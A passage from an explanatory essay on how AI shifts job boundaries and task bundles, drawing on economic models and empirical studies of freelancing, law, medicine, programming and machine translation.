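Jobs may change noticeably before firms save much from reorganising them. Near the best arrangement, moving a job's boundary slightly barely changes costs. In Gans's model, if an improvement in technology is one-tenth as large, the boundary moves about one-tenth as far, but moving it saves only about one-hundredth as much. Firms save more, and reorganise suddenly, when the number of jobs changes or when a machine's standard interface lets them split a job.

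AI can make jobs broader or narrower. Demirer and colleagues find that when AI reduces the skill a task needs, combining that task with others becomes cheaper, because the firm pays for less unused skill. Shorter tasks also favour broader jobs, but shorter hand-offs favour narrower ones, so if AI shortens both, firms could move either way. Gans gives the example of a hospital that has begun using AI to read scans. It could combine the remaining clinical work with supervising the model in one job, or hire a specialist for each.

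### Are people already combining tasks differently?

One sign that job boundaries are changing would be people using AI for work that used to be someone else's. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) looked for this in a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US users who had told OpenAI their occupation. Chin and Richmond used a model to match each message to an O*NET activity, then checked whether that activity belonged to the user's own occupation, to another of eight broad groups such as law, marketing and engineering, or to nearly everyone's work.

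Most messages (61.5 percent) were generic, such as requests for help with an email. Another 21.8 percent fell within the user's own occupation and 16.8 percent in someone else's. Leaving out the generic messages gives the widely quoted figure:

16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8) = 43.5 percent

The share was 56 percent for legal workers and 77 percent for customer service workers. Among users with typical message volumes, messages about other occupations' tasks made up 18.9 percent of all messages in workplaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. This could be because small firms have fewer specialists to ask.

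The 43.5 percent doesn't measure how much work has moved between occupations, because Chin and Richmond have no comparable record of what the same people did before ChatGPT. Lawyers have always had to calculate damages, and marketers have always talked to customers about products, though O*NET may associate these tasks with other jobs. People may also ask for help more often with unfamiliar work than with familiar work, in which case the messages would exaggerate its share of their day. Even a real change might not last, and Chin and Richmond leave open whether it will alter anyone's job responsibilities.

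In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork examined the work that clients pay for (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*). They used a language model to identify job postings that asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI's output. They also sorted the work in all postings into more than 400 standard tasks and listed every pair of tasks that appeared in the same posting. They counted a pair as uncommon if it had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before the generative AI era.

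| | AI-related postings | Other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Average share of task pairs that were uncommon | 8.4% | 2.4% |

The AI-related projects were only slightly broader, but they combined tasks in less common ways. Examples include building a chatbot and integrating it into an application, or generating video with AI, then editing it and adding motion graphics. Among postings with two or three tasks, the task pairs in AI-related work had appeared about 40 percent less often in earlier postings than the pairs in other work of the same type and month. This comparison left out pairs with fewer than 20 earlier postings, so entirely new combinations did not cause the difference.

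Clients also offered budgets about 52 percent higher for AI-related fixed-price projects, after adjusting for the type of work and the month. The hourly rates they posted were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to be buying bigger projects rather than paying much more for each hour.

About seven in every 100 task pairs from AI-related postings were uncommon. Most of these combined an AI task with a traditional one, as one would expect when clients start buying a new kind of work, and only two of the seven consisted entirely of traditional tasks. Chin and colleagues warn against concluding that AI has broadly caused traditional tasks to recombine.

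They call their results descriptive for other reasons too. They did not observe the same project with and without AI, and a client who wants an AI system may have a more ambitious project. Freelance postings also contain only work that clients were willing to buy from an outsider. If a task is too expensive to separate from an employee's job, it will rarely appear on Upwork, so the site is a poor place to look for the strongest bundles.

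Job advertisements provide evidence closer to ordinary employment. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) found that Chinese advertisements increasingly combined technical work with coordination, documentation and compliance. But employers often copy such phrases between advertisements, and the paper treats the pattern as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence that firms have redesigned jobs.

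### When AI takes the whole job

A high separation cost protects the lawyer only while the firm needs a person for at least one of the tasks. In the two-task example, if separation took two hours, removing the reading was not worthwhile, so the lawyer kept both tasks and the contract cost $370. Suppose AI then learns to negotiate as well and can do the entire contract for $160. The firm no longer has to separate the tasks, and the lawyer's time per contract falls from three hours to zero. With a weak bundle, the lawyer would first have been left with a narrower job.

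Garicano calls the level of ability at which AI can work alone the autonomy threshold, and compares it to the difference between cruise control and a self-driving car. Below the threshold, AI complements the worker. AI reaches it first in jobs made up of clean, easily checked tasks. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* gives nursing and store management as examples of jobs where AI is still mostly below the threshold, because the thinking is mixed with physical and social work.

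AI may come closer to replacing the worker when the job is writing to order. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, and that content writing made up about 14 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled. A client who wants a product description can get a complete one from a chatbot without hiring a writer. Of the 63 categories of work they compared, 43 either lost share on Upwork and were relatively common on ChatGPT, or gained share and were relatively uncommon there. The other 20 did not fit this pattern.

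In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) extend the argument from jobs to firms. They distinguish competence, which is how well someone does a task, from coordination, which is how well people or machines work together. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. Competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, which is pulled strongly towards the lower score, so each person alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat each person individually. But a team of its copies would still score only 3, so the human team would produce more per member if the teams coordinated equally well.

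Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. In the example, the number of workers that gives the highest output per worker is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the team's average ability to coordinate. At 0.75, the level of the coders and writers, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.95 it is 34. At 1 or above there is no upper limit, because each additional member helps the others more than it distracts them. Imas and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and present the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

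AI might reach that point because copies of a model can pass on their complete working state, whereas a person has to summarise what they know. In practice, this has been difficult. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research by Cemri and colleagues in which systems of several AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, partly because of lost context and poor verification. AI has improved a great deal since then, but Imas and colleagues also report that OpenAI researchers running thousands of agents on open mathematical problems still struggled to get them to divide the work productively.

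If machines learn to coordinate, separation costs inside existing firms may matter much less. A law firm that wants AI to read contracts has to take that task out of somebody's job, but a new company staffed by AI agents doesn't. Imas and colleagues find that human employment changes gradually when AI replaces people within mixed firms, but can fall suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones. The law firm's lawyers could then lose their work even if their employer never found it worthwhile to automate any of their tasks.

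*Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* argues that paid work would disappear only if AI also solved the problems that led firms to employ people. Garicano's essay emphasises one of these problems, that contracts never cover everything. A construction contract may require completion in March but not specify what happens if the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone needs the authority to decide, and others are more likely to accept the decision if that person will bear the consequences. This is a reason to expect some people to remain in charge of work that AI could otherwise do alone, although one manager can settle disputes for many electricians and plumbers, or many AI agents.

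## What a professional carries from one task to the next

A lawyer who reads a supplier's draft contract produces a marked-up copy and learns things that help in the negotiation. Reading contracts over the years also keeps the lawyer good at it. If the firm gives the reading to AI, it still gets its marked-up copy, but it may lose the understanding of this deal and, more slowly, the skill to understand the next one. A task list leaves out this understanding and skill because they aren't outputs.

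### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi argued that they rely on the features while attending to the face as a whole. Switching attention to the parts can spoil a performance, as when a pianist starts thinking about individual fingers and loses track of the piece.

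Polanyi also described a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees ribs, a heart and some blotches, and suspects the experts of making up the rest. After some weeks of looking at X-rays while a radiologist talks about them, the student begins to see the lungs and the signs of disease. The radiologist's remarks make sense only alongside the X-rays, so a transcript alone would not have taught the student to see these things. *LAIbor Economics* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, likewise describes tacit knowledge as often learned through immersion and practice.

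Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge experts could write down. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, hold that an expert's explanation can only approximate the intuition behind a judgement. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, whose view they reject, thinks experts combine analysis with a large store of separate patterns. If Gobet is right, someone could in principle record much of this knowledge, though the record would be enormous.

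AI may be able to learn some tacit knowledge. A language model learns from examples, much as a student does, and the thousands of contracts that lawyers have drafted may show what they cannot explain. Knowledge that leaves no trace in text is harder for AI to learn. *What AI Can't Know*, from emlyon business school, gives the example of lawyers' ability to navigate the courts, and argues that such expertise, which depends on relationships, "will not show up in the training datasets".

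### The whole and its parts

Hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, gives a different reason to doubt that a professional's tasks can be separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* describes the traditional version of the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader can't understand the parts of a text without understanding the whole, or the whole without understanding the parts. The reader therefore starts with a guess about one and uses it to revise the other.

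Suppose clause 4 of a contract lets the supplier deliver in instalments, which looks harmless. Clause 30 limits the supplier's liability to the price of the delivery that went wrong. Together, the two clauses let the supplier reduce its liability by sending smaller deliveries. The lawyer then rereads the contract from the beginning with a new idea of what the supplier is trying to do, and may interpret other clauses differently too. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, in a passage quoted in First Things' *Hermeneutical circle*, wrote that understanding moves "constantly from the whole to the part and back to the whole".

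Reading a draft and deciding what matters in the deal depend on each other, so they don't fit easily into a sequence of steps. Translators who work one sentence at a time have a similar problem.

However, the circle is a weaker argument against dividing work than it may seem. Even within hermeneutics, some philosophers dispute whether interpretation is circular. The circle also describes how understanding develops, without limiting how many people can take part. Two lawyers who share an office can go back and forth between the clauses and the deal by talking to each other.

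*On Repeat* (2026) concludes that moving back and forth between the parts of a task helps most when the task is unfamiliar. In its experiment, people played Scrabble or ran a simulated lemonade stand. Some moved back and forth between the parts, while others finished one part before starting the next. Moving back and forth improved performance in the first work period but not in the second, when it sometimes made performance worse. If the same is true of law, dividing up a firm's fortieth lease for the same landlord would do less harm than dividing up its first contract in a new industry. But the tasks in the experiment were very different from legal work, and none required people to interpret a document.

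### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, a professional collects the facts of a case and decides what kind of problem it is. Treatment is what the professional does about the problem. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment isn't obvious.

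Suppose a client complains that a supplier "keeps messing us about". The lawyer asks some questions and finds that deliveries are late under a contract that sets no dates (diagnosis). A lawsuit would probably fail, and the client can't replace this supplier before spring (inference). The lawyer therefore negotiates a delivery schedule and doesn't pursue the old complaints (treatment). The diagnosis could produce a memo and the treatment a new clause, so both are easy to put on a task list. The inference may not produce any document, although it determined what the clause should say.

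*The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book, explains that in his account professions compete for work rather than owning a fixed set of tasks, and that some, such as lawyers and accountants, negotiate ways to share it. A profession's distinguishing feature is abstract knowledge that its members can apply to new problems.

Professionals routinely divide the work of interpretation. Partners in law firms rely on juniors to read documents, historians use editions of letters that other people transcribed, and doctors act on test results from laboratories they never visit. These practices contradict the strong conclusion one could draw from Polanyi, Gadamer and Abbott, that nobody can divide interpretation without destroying it.

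A weaker claim is that dividing interpretation loses some of the understanding that comes from doing the work, which is one of the things that make a bundle strong. The loss can matter little in routine work and a great deal in an unusual case.

The best place to divide the work may also be within the tasks on the list rather than between them. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) considers social scientists who hand research to AI agents, and sorts the work by how fully it could be turned into explicit procedures and how much tacit knowledge it needs. Zhang concludes that every stage of a project includes some work to delegate and some to keep. In a literature review, for example, an agent might do the searching while the researcher decides which disagreement is worth studying.

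### Fitting a job into a small window

In *Configuration Work* (2025), Alcaras and Ricci studied what happens when people try to divide their own work for a language model. From September 2024 to March 2025, they followed eight final-year master's students at Sciences Po, an elite university in Paris, who had worked as interns, research assistants or project assistants. Two were legal interns. The students shared more than 600 conversations with chatbots, filled 400 pages with notes and exercises, and discussed their experiences in 30 hours of meetings.

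Most began with tasks that already had clear boundaries, such as translating a text, formatting references or writing a piece of code. To go further, they had to do what Alcaras and Ricci call discretization, breaking work into units the model can process. Alice, one of the legal interns, found that the model did poorly on work she thought of as a single task unless she split it up and went step by step. Camille, the other, said her work built up over a long time, while the model responded to one request after another and then did poorly when she asked for an overall answer.

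Giving the AI more context did not always help. Constance, a research assistant, found that long prompts led to less relevant answers, so she began using many separate chats. The answers became more precise, but she then had to keep track of how they fitted together.

Camille also did what Abbott calls diagnosis herself, before she put a question to the model. She said the hardest part of legal reasoning was working out what a client with a muddled question really needed to know, and that she had to do the same thing again for the model. A record of her chats would show AI answering legal questions, but not that Camille had first turned a client's problem into a question that AI could answer.

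Alcaras and Ricci's study shows that dividing the work takes effort, but not how much, because they did not measure time or quality. The participants were beginners using models that are now old. A partner who has spent twenty years giving work to juniors may be much better at dividing it. But Alcaras and Ricci say that two later groups, one of mid-career artists and cultural producers, had similar experiences.

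The students kept using AI for standard tasks, where they appreciated the time it saved. They did not see their difficulties as a reason to stop.

### What a model finds and what it uses

Even when all the relevant facts are in one document, finding a fact is different from letting it affect a judgement. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this with AI systems that read company reports and give investment advice. They wrote a paragraph about a specific risk for each of 12 American companies, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaking, and put it into a condensed version of the company's annual report. The model then judged whether to buy or sell the shares. Liu and Liu repeated the test with five neutral paragraphs in place of the risk and calculated

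influence of the risk = judgement with the risk paragraph − average judgement with the neutral ones

They then padded the report with unrelated accounting and legal prose, increasing its length from 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 128,000. Everything about the company stayed the same. In separate requests, they asked the model what the report said about the risk. These are the results for their main model, a version of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters:

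| Length in tokens | Increase in the model's tendency to say "sell" | Companies whose risk it could state correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 percentage points | 12 of 12 |
| 8,000 | 0.5 | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 | 12 of 12 |
| 128,000 | 0.4 | 12 of 12 |

In the two longest versions, the risk had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph. Liu and Liu use the term "retrieval-integration gap" for the difference between what a model can report and what affects its judgement. But when they varied the severity of the risk, the model could still usually distinguish a worse risk from a milder one at 128,000 tokens. The difference between its responses to the mildest and most serious risks had shrunk by a factor of 5.6.

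Someone who rated these as separate tasks would conclude that AI could find the risks and write the recommendation. Both ratings could be correct even if the recommendation did not take the risks into account.

Liu and Liu also removed real risk disclosures from 20 published reports. This changed the judgement of the most capable open model they tested by 3.7 points in a short excerpt, but not at all in the full report. The 3.7-point change narrowly missed statistical significance. The model could state the disclosure correctly in all 20 full reports.

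Some ways of organising the work made a large difference. In the most successful one, the model first answered a question about the specific risk, and Liu and Liu placed that answer just before the request for a recommendation. This raised the risk's influence from 0.4 to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. In the least successful, the model summarised the report section by section and then decided from its notes. The risk had no influence at any length, because the notes left it out in all 24 tests at the shortest length and in 21 of 24 at the longest. The model took the notes without information about what the decision would depend on, and filled the limited space with revenue and expenses, as a junior lawyer told to summarise everything might.

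The first method worked because Liu and Liu already knew which risk to ask about. In ordinary work, somebody has to notice that the loan condition is the risk that matters, and noticing it may be most of the interpretation. Liu and Liu also measured how far the judgement moved, not whether it was right. Even in the shortest report, their best method made the risk four times as influential as simply reading the report did, and nobody knows which reaction was more appropriate.

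More capable models did better. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the risk raised the estimated chance of default by 10.5 points at the shortest length and 3.4 at the longest. In qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, it raised the estimate by 6.1 points at 2,000 tokens and 3.2 at 128,000, but that decline could be due to chance. The gap could be much smaller in the strongest available models, none of which was tested. The paper is also a very preliminary draft.

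### Which context can AI get?

Camille's complaint that the model could not build on earlier versions is largely about chatbots. AI agents can read a firm's files, save notes and return to them later. Zhang's example is scholar-skill, an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that covers a research project from the first idea to submission. It saves a log after every literature search, keeps a numbered list of tables and figures that the results section must use, and draws on notes about the style of 127 published papers. Zhang describes how the system works but does not test whether it improves the research. Together with long context windows, which let a model take in hundreds of pages at once, such tools might supply much of the context AI used to lack, though how much they help depends on why it was missing.

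Some context is already written down in earlier contracts, emails and the client's file. The problem is then mostly giving the AI access to it, which a firm can often do by connecting its systems. Liu and Liu's results suggest that access alone may not be enough, since their models failed to use facts they had been given. The results also suggest that better models and better-organised work can help.

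Other context could be written down, but nobody has done it. A client might mention on the phone that the delivery date matters more than the price. Recording and transcribing the call would capture this with little effort. Explaining why the firm never accepts a certain clause takes longer, but the firm can reuse the explanation. If a lawyer spends an hour writing it and it saves five minutes on each contract, the firm recovers the hour after 12 contracts. A one-off case may be quicker to do than to explain. And if Polanyi was right, the explanation will be incomplete, because the lawyer knows things they cannot put into words.

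People also have reasons not to put some information in writing. A client who is running out of money may tell a lawyer in person but not want it in a file. An employee may know that a colleague's figures are unreliable but prefer not to write it down. A longer context window would not help an AI get this information, but stronger confidentiality might, and so might a relationship in which the client trusts the person asking.

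Sometimes people say part of what they mean and expect the listener to work out the rest. Akhtar (2026), in *Between Algorithm (AI) and Intuition (Human)*, compared a designer's reading of 20 students' comments on video-meeting software with an analysis by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. One student wrote that teachers "do not encourage separate group discussions". The model treated this as a request to make breakout rooms easier to find, while the designer read it as a criticism of the teaching. The designer's reading is plausible, but Akhtar does not report asking the students what they meant, so the comparison doesn't show which reading was right.

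People may even tell AI things they would not tell a colleague. Alice told Alcaras and Ricci that she felt safe asking ChatGPT questions that might make her look stupid at work. Whether people tell AI more or less than they tell a professional probably depends on what they are hiding and from whom.

### Learning one task by doing another

In the working paper *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell suggests that employers may combine tasks into jobs because doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, the programmer may be slower at debugging it because they didn't write it themselves. If they are only half as productive at debugging, it fills the whole day and AI saves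 no time.

The same calculation works for any division of the day. If AI takes over a share s of the worker's time, and productivity at the remaining tasks falls to a fraction p of what it was, then

time needed afterwards = time needed before × (1 − s) / p

AI saves time only if p is greater than 1 − s, where s is the share of the work AI does and p is the professional's productivity at the rest, as a fraction of its earlier level. If AI does 10 percent of the work, a 10 percent loss of productivity at the rest cancels the gain, but if it does 90 percent, the loss would have to be 90 percent.

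This makes the last tasks more valuable to automate than the first. Suppose a job has four one-hour tasks, and AI can do any of them at no cost. In the table below, each task the worker gives up lowers the worker's productivity at the remaining tasks by an eighth of its original level (some learning across tasks) or a quarter (strong learning).

| Tasks done by AI | Hours with no learning across tasks | Hours with some learning | Hours with strong learning |
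|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When workers learn a lot from one task that helps them with the others, AI may be able to do three-quarters of a job without saving any time, then save all of it once it masters the last task. Trammell concludes that workers may keep doing tasks that AI could do, in order to stay productive at the ones it can't. Adoption jumps in his model because workers know less about the tasks that remain, whereas in Gans and Goldfarb's it jumps because workers concentrate on fewer tasks.

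Trammell thought that a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, who were working with Anthropic, had found "basically just that". For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a short task using a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

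The experiment supports the direction of the effect Trammell argues for, but not its size. Shen and Tamkin tested understanding with a quiz and did not measure how long people took to debug code that AI had written. The experiment also covered only a single session with an unfamiliar library, so it is better evidence about learning a skill than about losing one.

Programmers' scores seemed to depend a great deal on how they used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code tended to score below 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked follow-up questions about the code it wrote, tended to score 65 percent or more. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway. But if the way they used it caused even part of the difference, people can sometimes give AI a task and still learn what the task teaches.

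### Doctors before and after routine AI

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals can get worse at a task after using AI comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*). Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen, and doctors then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

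| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI had made them less attentive when they worked without it.

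But something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics did 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients could also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The lower rate *with* AI in the second period suggests that something besides lost skill may have contributed, although doctors who had become less attentive might do worse with AI too. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. If the doctors had merely got used to waiting for a signal on the screen, they might recover quickly.

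Both studies measure how sharing a task with AI affects a person's ability at that task. They don't measure whether a doctor who looks less carefully also becomes worse at deciding what to do about a growth, or whether a lawyer who no longer reads contracts becomes a worse negotiator. The interpretive professions most need evidence on whether AI use in one task weakens ability at others.

### When lost skill matters

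People have always let skills lapse when machines made them unnecessary. Few accountants need to add long columns of figures in their heads, and their clients are no worse off. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of the labour market, where AI can simplify a task so that less skilled people can do work they could not get before. In its estimates, simplification is the main reason AI narrows wage inequality, and average wages rise whether AI progresses slowly or quickly.

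Losing a skill matters more when people still have to deal with the machine's failures. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) traces this concern to 1980s research on automation, which found that operators remain responsible for exceptional situations but lose the practice they need to handle them.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80 percent of cases. AI is available in all but one case out of 20, and when the doctor uses it, they catch half of its mistakes. If the doctor's skill declines, they are right in only 60 percent of cases when working alone, and they catch only a tenth of the AI's mistakes.

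| | AI is right in 95% of cases | AI is right in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor keeps the skill | 96.6% right overall | 89.5% right overall |
| Doctor loses the skill | 93.7% | 80.9% |

Losing the skill reduces the benefit of the better AI by about 3 percentage points, but patients are still much better off than they were without AI. With the weaker AI, the reduction is almost 9 points, which is nearly the whole benefit. So whether the loss is tolerable depends on how often and how badly AI fails. When a mistake can be fatal, regular practice without AI may be justified even if such mistakes are rare.

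Testing people without AI may not reveal whether they have kept the skills they need. In an example from *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, two ways of learning both leave people 68 percent accurate on their own, but not equally able to handle the cases that AI gets wrong. One person may have kept skills that duplicate the AI's, while another has kept the ones it lacks, so the best way to divide the next work with AI is different for each. The paper also points out that delegating a task can leave someone with less practice at doing it but make them better at supervising it.

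Supervising work does not always require being able to do it. A client who cannot draft a contract can still see that it leaves out the delivery date. But if a summary of the contract leaves out an important clause, noticing the omission may take knowledge that people gain by reading many contracts. Rousse and Scapini argue that professionals will increasingly direct and vouch for work they could not do themselves, and that this takes judgement. They worry that AI is removing the junior jobs in which people used to develop that judgement, and they propose apprenticeships that use AI under a mentor's guidance.

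A junior professional's work produces a document and also gives the junior experience. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes letting AI solve a student's practice problem as delegating the task. The solution itself is worth very little, because the exercise was meant to build the student's skill. A law firm's contracts, by contrast, are valuable even if nobody learns from working on them, so the firm has a reason to give that work to AI and let other firms train the next generation of lawyers.

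*Automation, Learning and Career Dynamics* (2026) models the effect on a whole economy. Workers learn by doing tasks and later become managers, who maintain the range of tasks that the economy can do. If people can learn a lot from their work, the economy can settle into a state with a lot of learning or one with little. In the first state, cheaper automation makes people better off, partly because it increases learning. In the second, it pushes the economy into a trap in which people do not build up enough skill. The best policy in the model is to tax profits from automation and subsidize, at the same rate, what managers spend on maintaining the range of tasks.

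## Translation, where the work was split into sentences

Many translators already split their work with a machine, as the task-based view describes. Software cuts a text into segments, usually sentences, and a machine translates each one. A person then corrects the result. This is called post-editing, and it usually pays less per word than translating from scratch. Interpreters and translators came first in Microsoft's exposure ranking, so their experience helps show what happens when firms act on a high score.

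Translation was already split into segments before AI came into use. Computer-assisted translation tools, which translators began using in the 1990s, store finished translations and suggest one when a similar segment turns up again. Neural machine translation arrived around 2016, and its suggestions could appear in the same place on the screen, so companies could hand the first draft to a machine without redesigning the job. *Technology adoption among Danish translators* (Flanagan, Dam Jensen and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Language Industry Survey of 2025, in which 69 percent of independent professionals used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58 percent a year earlier. The paper also discusses "digital Taylorism", the translation scholar Joss Moorkens's term for companies breaking translation into small chunks and closely monitoring each step.

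Paying by the word gives translators a reason to treat segments as separate even when they aren't. Suppose a translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, earning $48 an hour. Post-editing a 2,000-word article at 6 cents a word pays $120. If correcting the sentences one by one takes two hours, the translator earns $60 an hour. But making the names and tone consistent throughout might take another hour and a half, which would reduce earnings to about $34 an hour.

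### Sentences and whole documents

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored the translations one sentence at a time. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) suspected that this method hid a difference in quality between the two. They asked professional translators to choose between the system's version and a human one, sometimes of a single sentence and sometimes of a whole article. One group also saw the Chinese original and judged adequacy, or how well the translation expressed the original's meaning. Another group saw only the English and judged fluency.

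| | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The machine's lead in adequacy on single sentences could easily be due to chance, but the human lead on whole documents was statistically significant. Only four translators rated each quality, and they often disagreed, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

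One of the articles was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different sentences. Someone who saw only one of those sentences could not tell that the name had changed. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which the machine wrote about the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next.

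The system translated each sentence without seeing the others, so it could not do what the hermeneutic circle describes and use the whole text to understand its parts. Six human translators who each received one sentence and never spoke to each other might also have given the app several names, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of dividing a text than about the limits of machines.

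### When the machine reads the whole document

Language models can now take in an entire article at once. In 2025 the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs an annual competition, gave entrants whole documents and let them choose whether to split the text. Annotators then marked errors and, for most languages, scored each segment from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Scores varied widely by language, with the best system averaging about 91 points from English into Japanese but only 11.5 into Maasai, an East African language with little text for models to learn from.

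Surprisingly, literary texts got the highest scores. From English into Chinese, the best system scored 98.3 on fiction and 87.7 on news. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the news articles were harder, because they had deliberately chosen difficult ones but had too few stories to do the same for fiction. They also suggest that annotators who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that fails to convey the author's voice.

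A later experiment suggests that this kind of scoring misses coherence as well. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) made incoherent documents by combining segments from different Korean translations of English texts from the 2025 competition. Korean is a demanding test because its grammar marks how politely people address each other, so a change of translator can change the level of politeness halfway through a conversation. Ten professional translators scored the documents using the competition's main method. Coherent documents averaged 86.1 points and the mixed ones 86.9.

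Readers could nevertheless notice the difference. When Kim and colleagues showed people two versions of a passage and asked which was the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one in 87.3 percent of trials. The competition's scoring method could not record this difference, because each score and marked error applied to a single segment. Its high scores therefore show that machines translate individual segments well, but not whether they produce coherent documents. Kim and colleagues studied only one language pair and did not measure how much the inconsistency would bother an ordinary reader.

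In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked readers to compare published English translations with versions by two AI agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The excerpts were roughly the first 8,000 words of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese. One agent read the excerpt and wrote guidelines on terms and tone. The other translated it in chunks of about 1,000 tokens, each accompanied by information about the whole text. The agents then reviewed and revised the chunks, joined them, and checked the full draft for consistency.

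Fifteen avid readers each compared a human and a machine translation of two books. After reading the full excerpts, they preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. A day or more later, they compared the translations again in passages of about 300 words and chose the human one 522 times out of 772, or 68 percent, which was statistically significant. One reader described a human translation as "having soul", while a machine translation was called "translation for dummies". The quality of the machine translations also varied more within a single book.

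Readers still gave 54 percent of the machine's versions a 4 or 5 out of 5 for wanting to read on, compared with 66 percent of the human ones. They identified the machine's version in only 17 of 30 comparisons, close to chance, and tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. They compared the English versions with each other, not with the originals, so their preferences don't show which version is more faithful.

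In 2018, seeing more of the text had strengthened the preference for human translation. Ferstler and colleagues found about the same preference in short passages (68 percent) as in long excerpts (63 percent). The comparison is imperfect because the readers already knew the whole excerpt when they judged the passages. But it suggests that much of what readers still dislike about machine translation is visible on a single page and does not come mainly from splitting the text.

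Legal translation depends less on voice and more on consistent terms. If a contract calls the same payment a "fee" in one clause and a "charge" in another, a court may have to decide whether the parties meant two different things. WMT (2025), the organisers' report on a terminology competition, described translation of scientific, financial and legal texts as "far from being solved". Systems did better with a proper glossary, though long financial documents remained difficult. When firms divide a text, a glossary can restore some of the context lost between segments at very little cost, but it would not help a translator who misunderstands how two clauses work together.

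### Employment and pay

*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) gives the most careful estimate of the effect on jobs. It compares American cities and regions by how much people used Google Translate, which became available as a phone app in 2010. Translator employment was weaker where people used it more.

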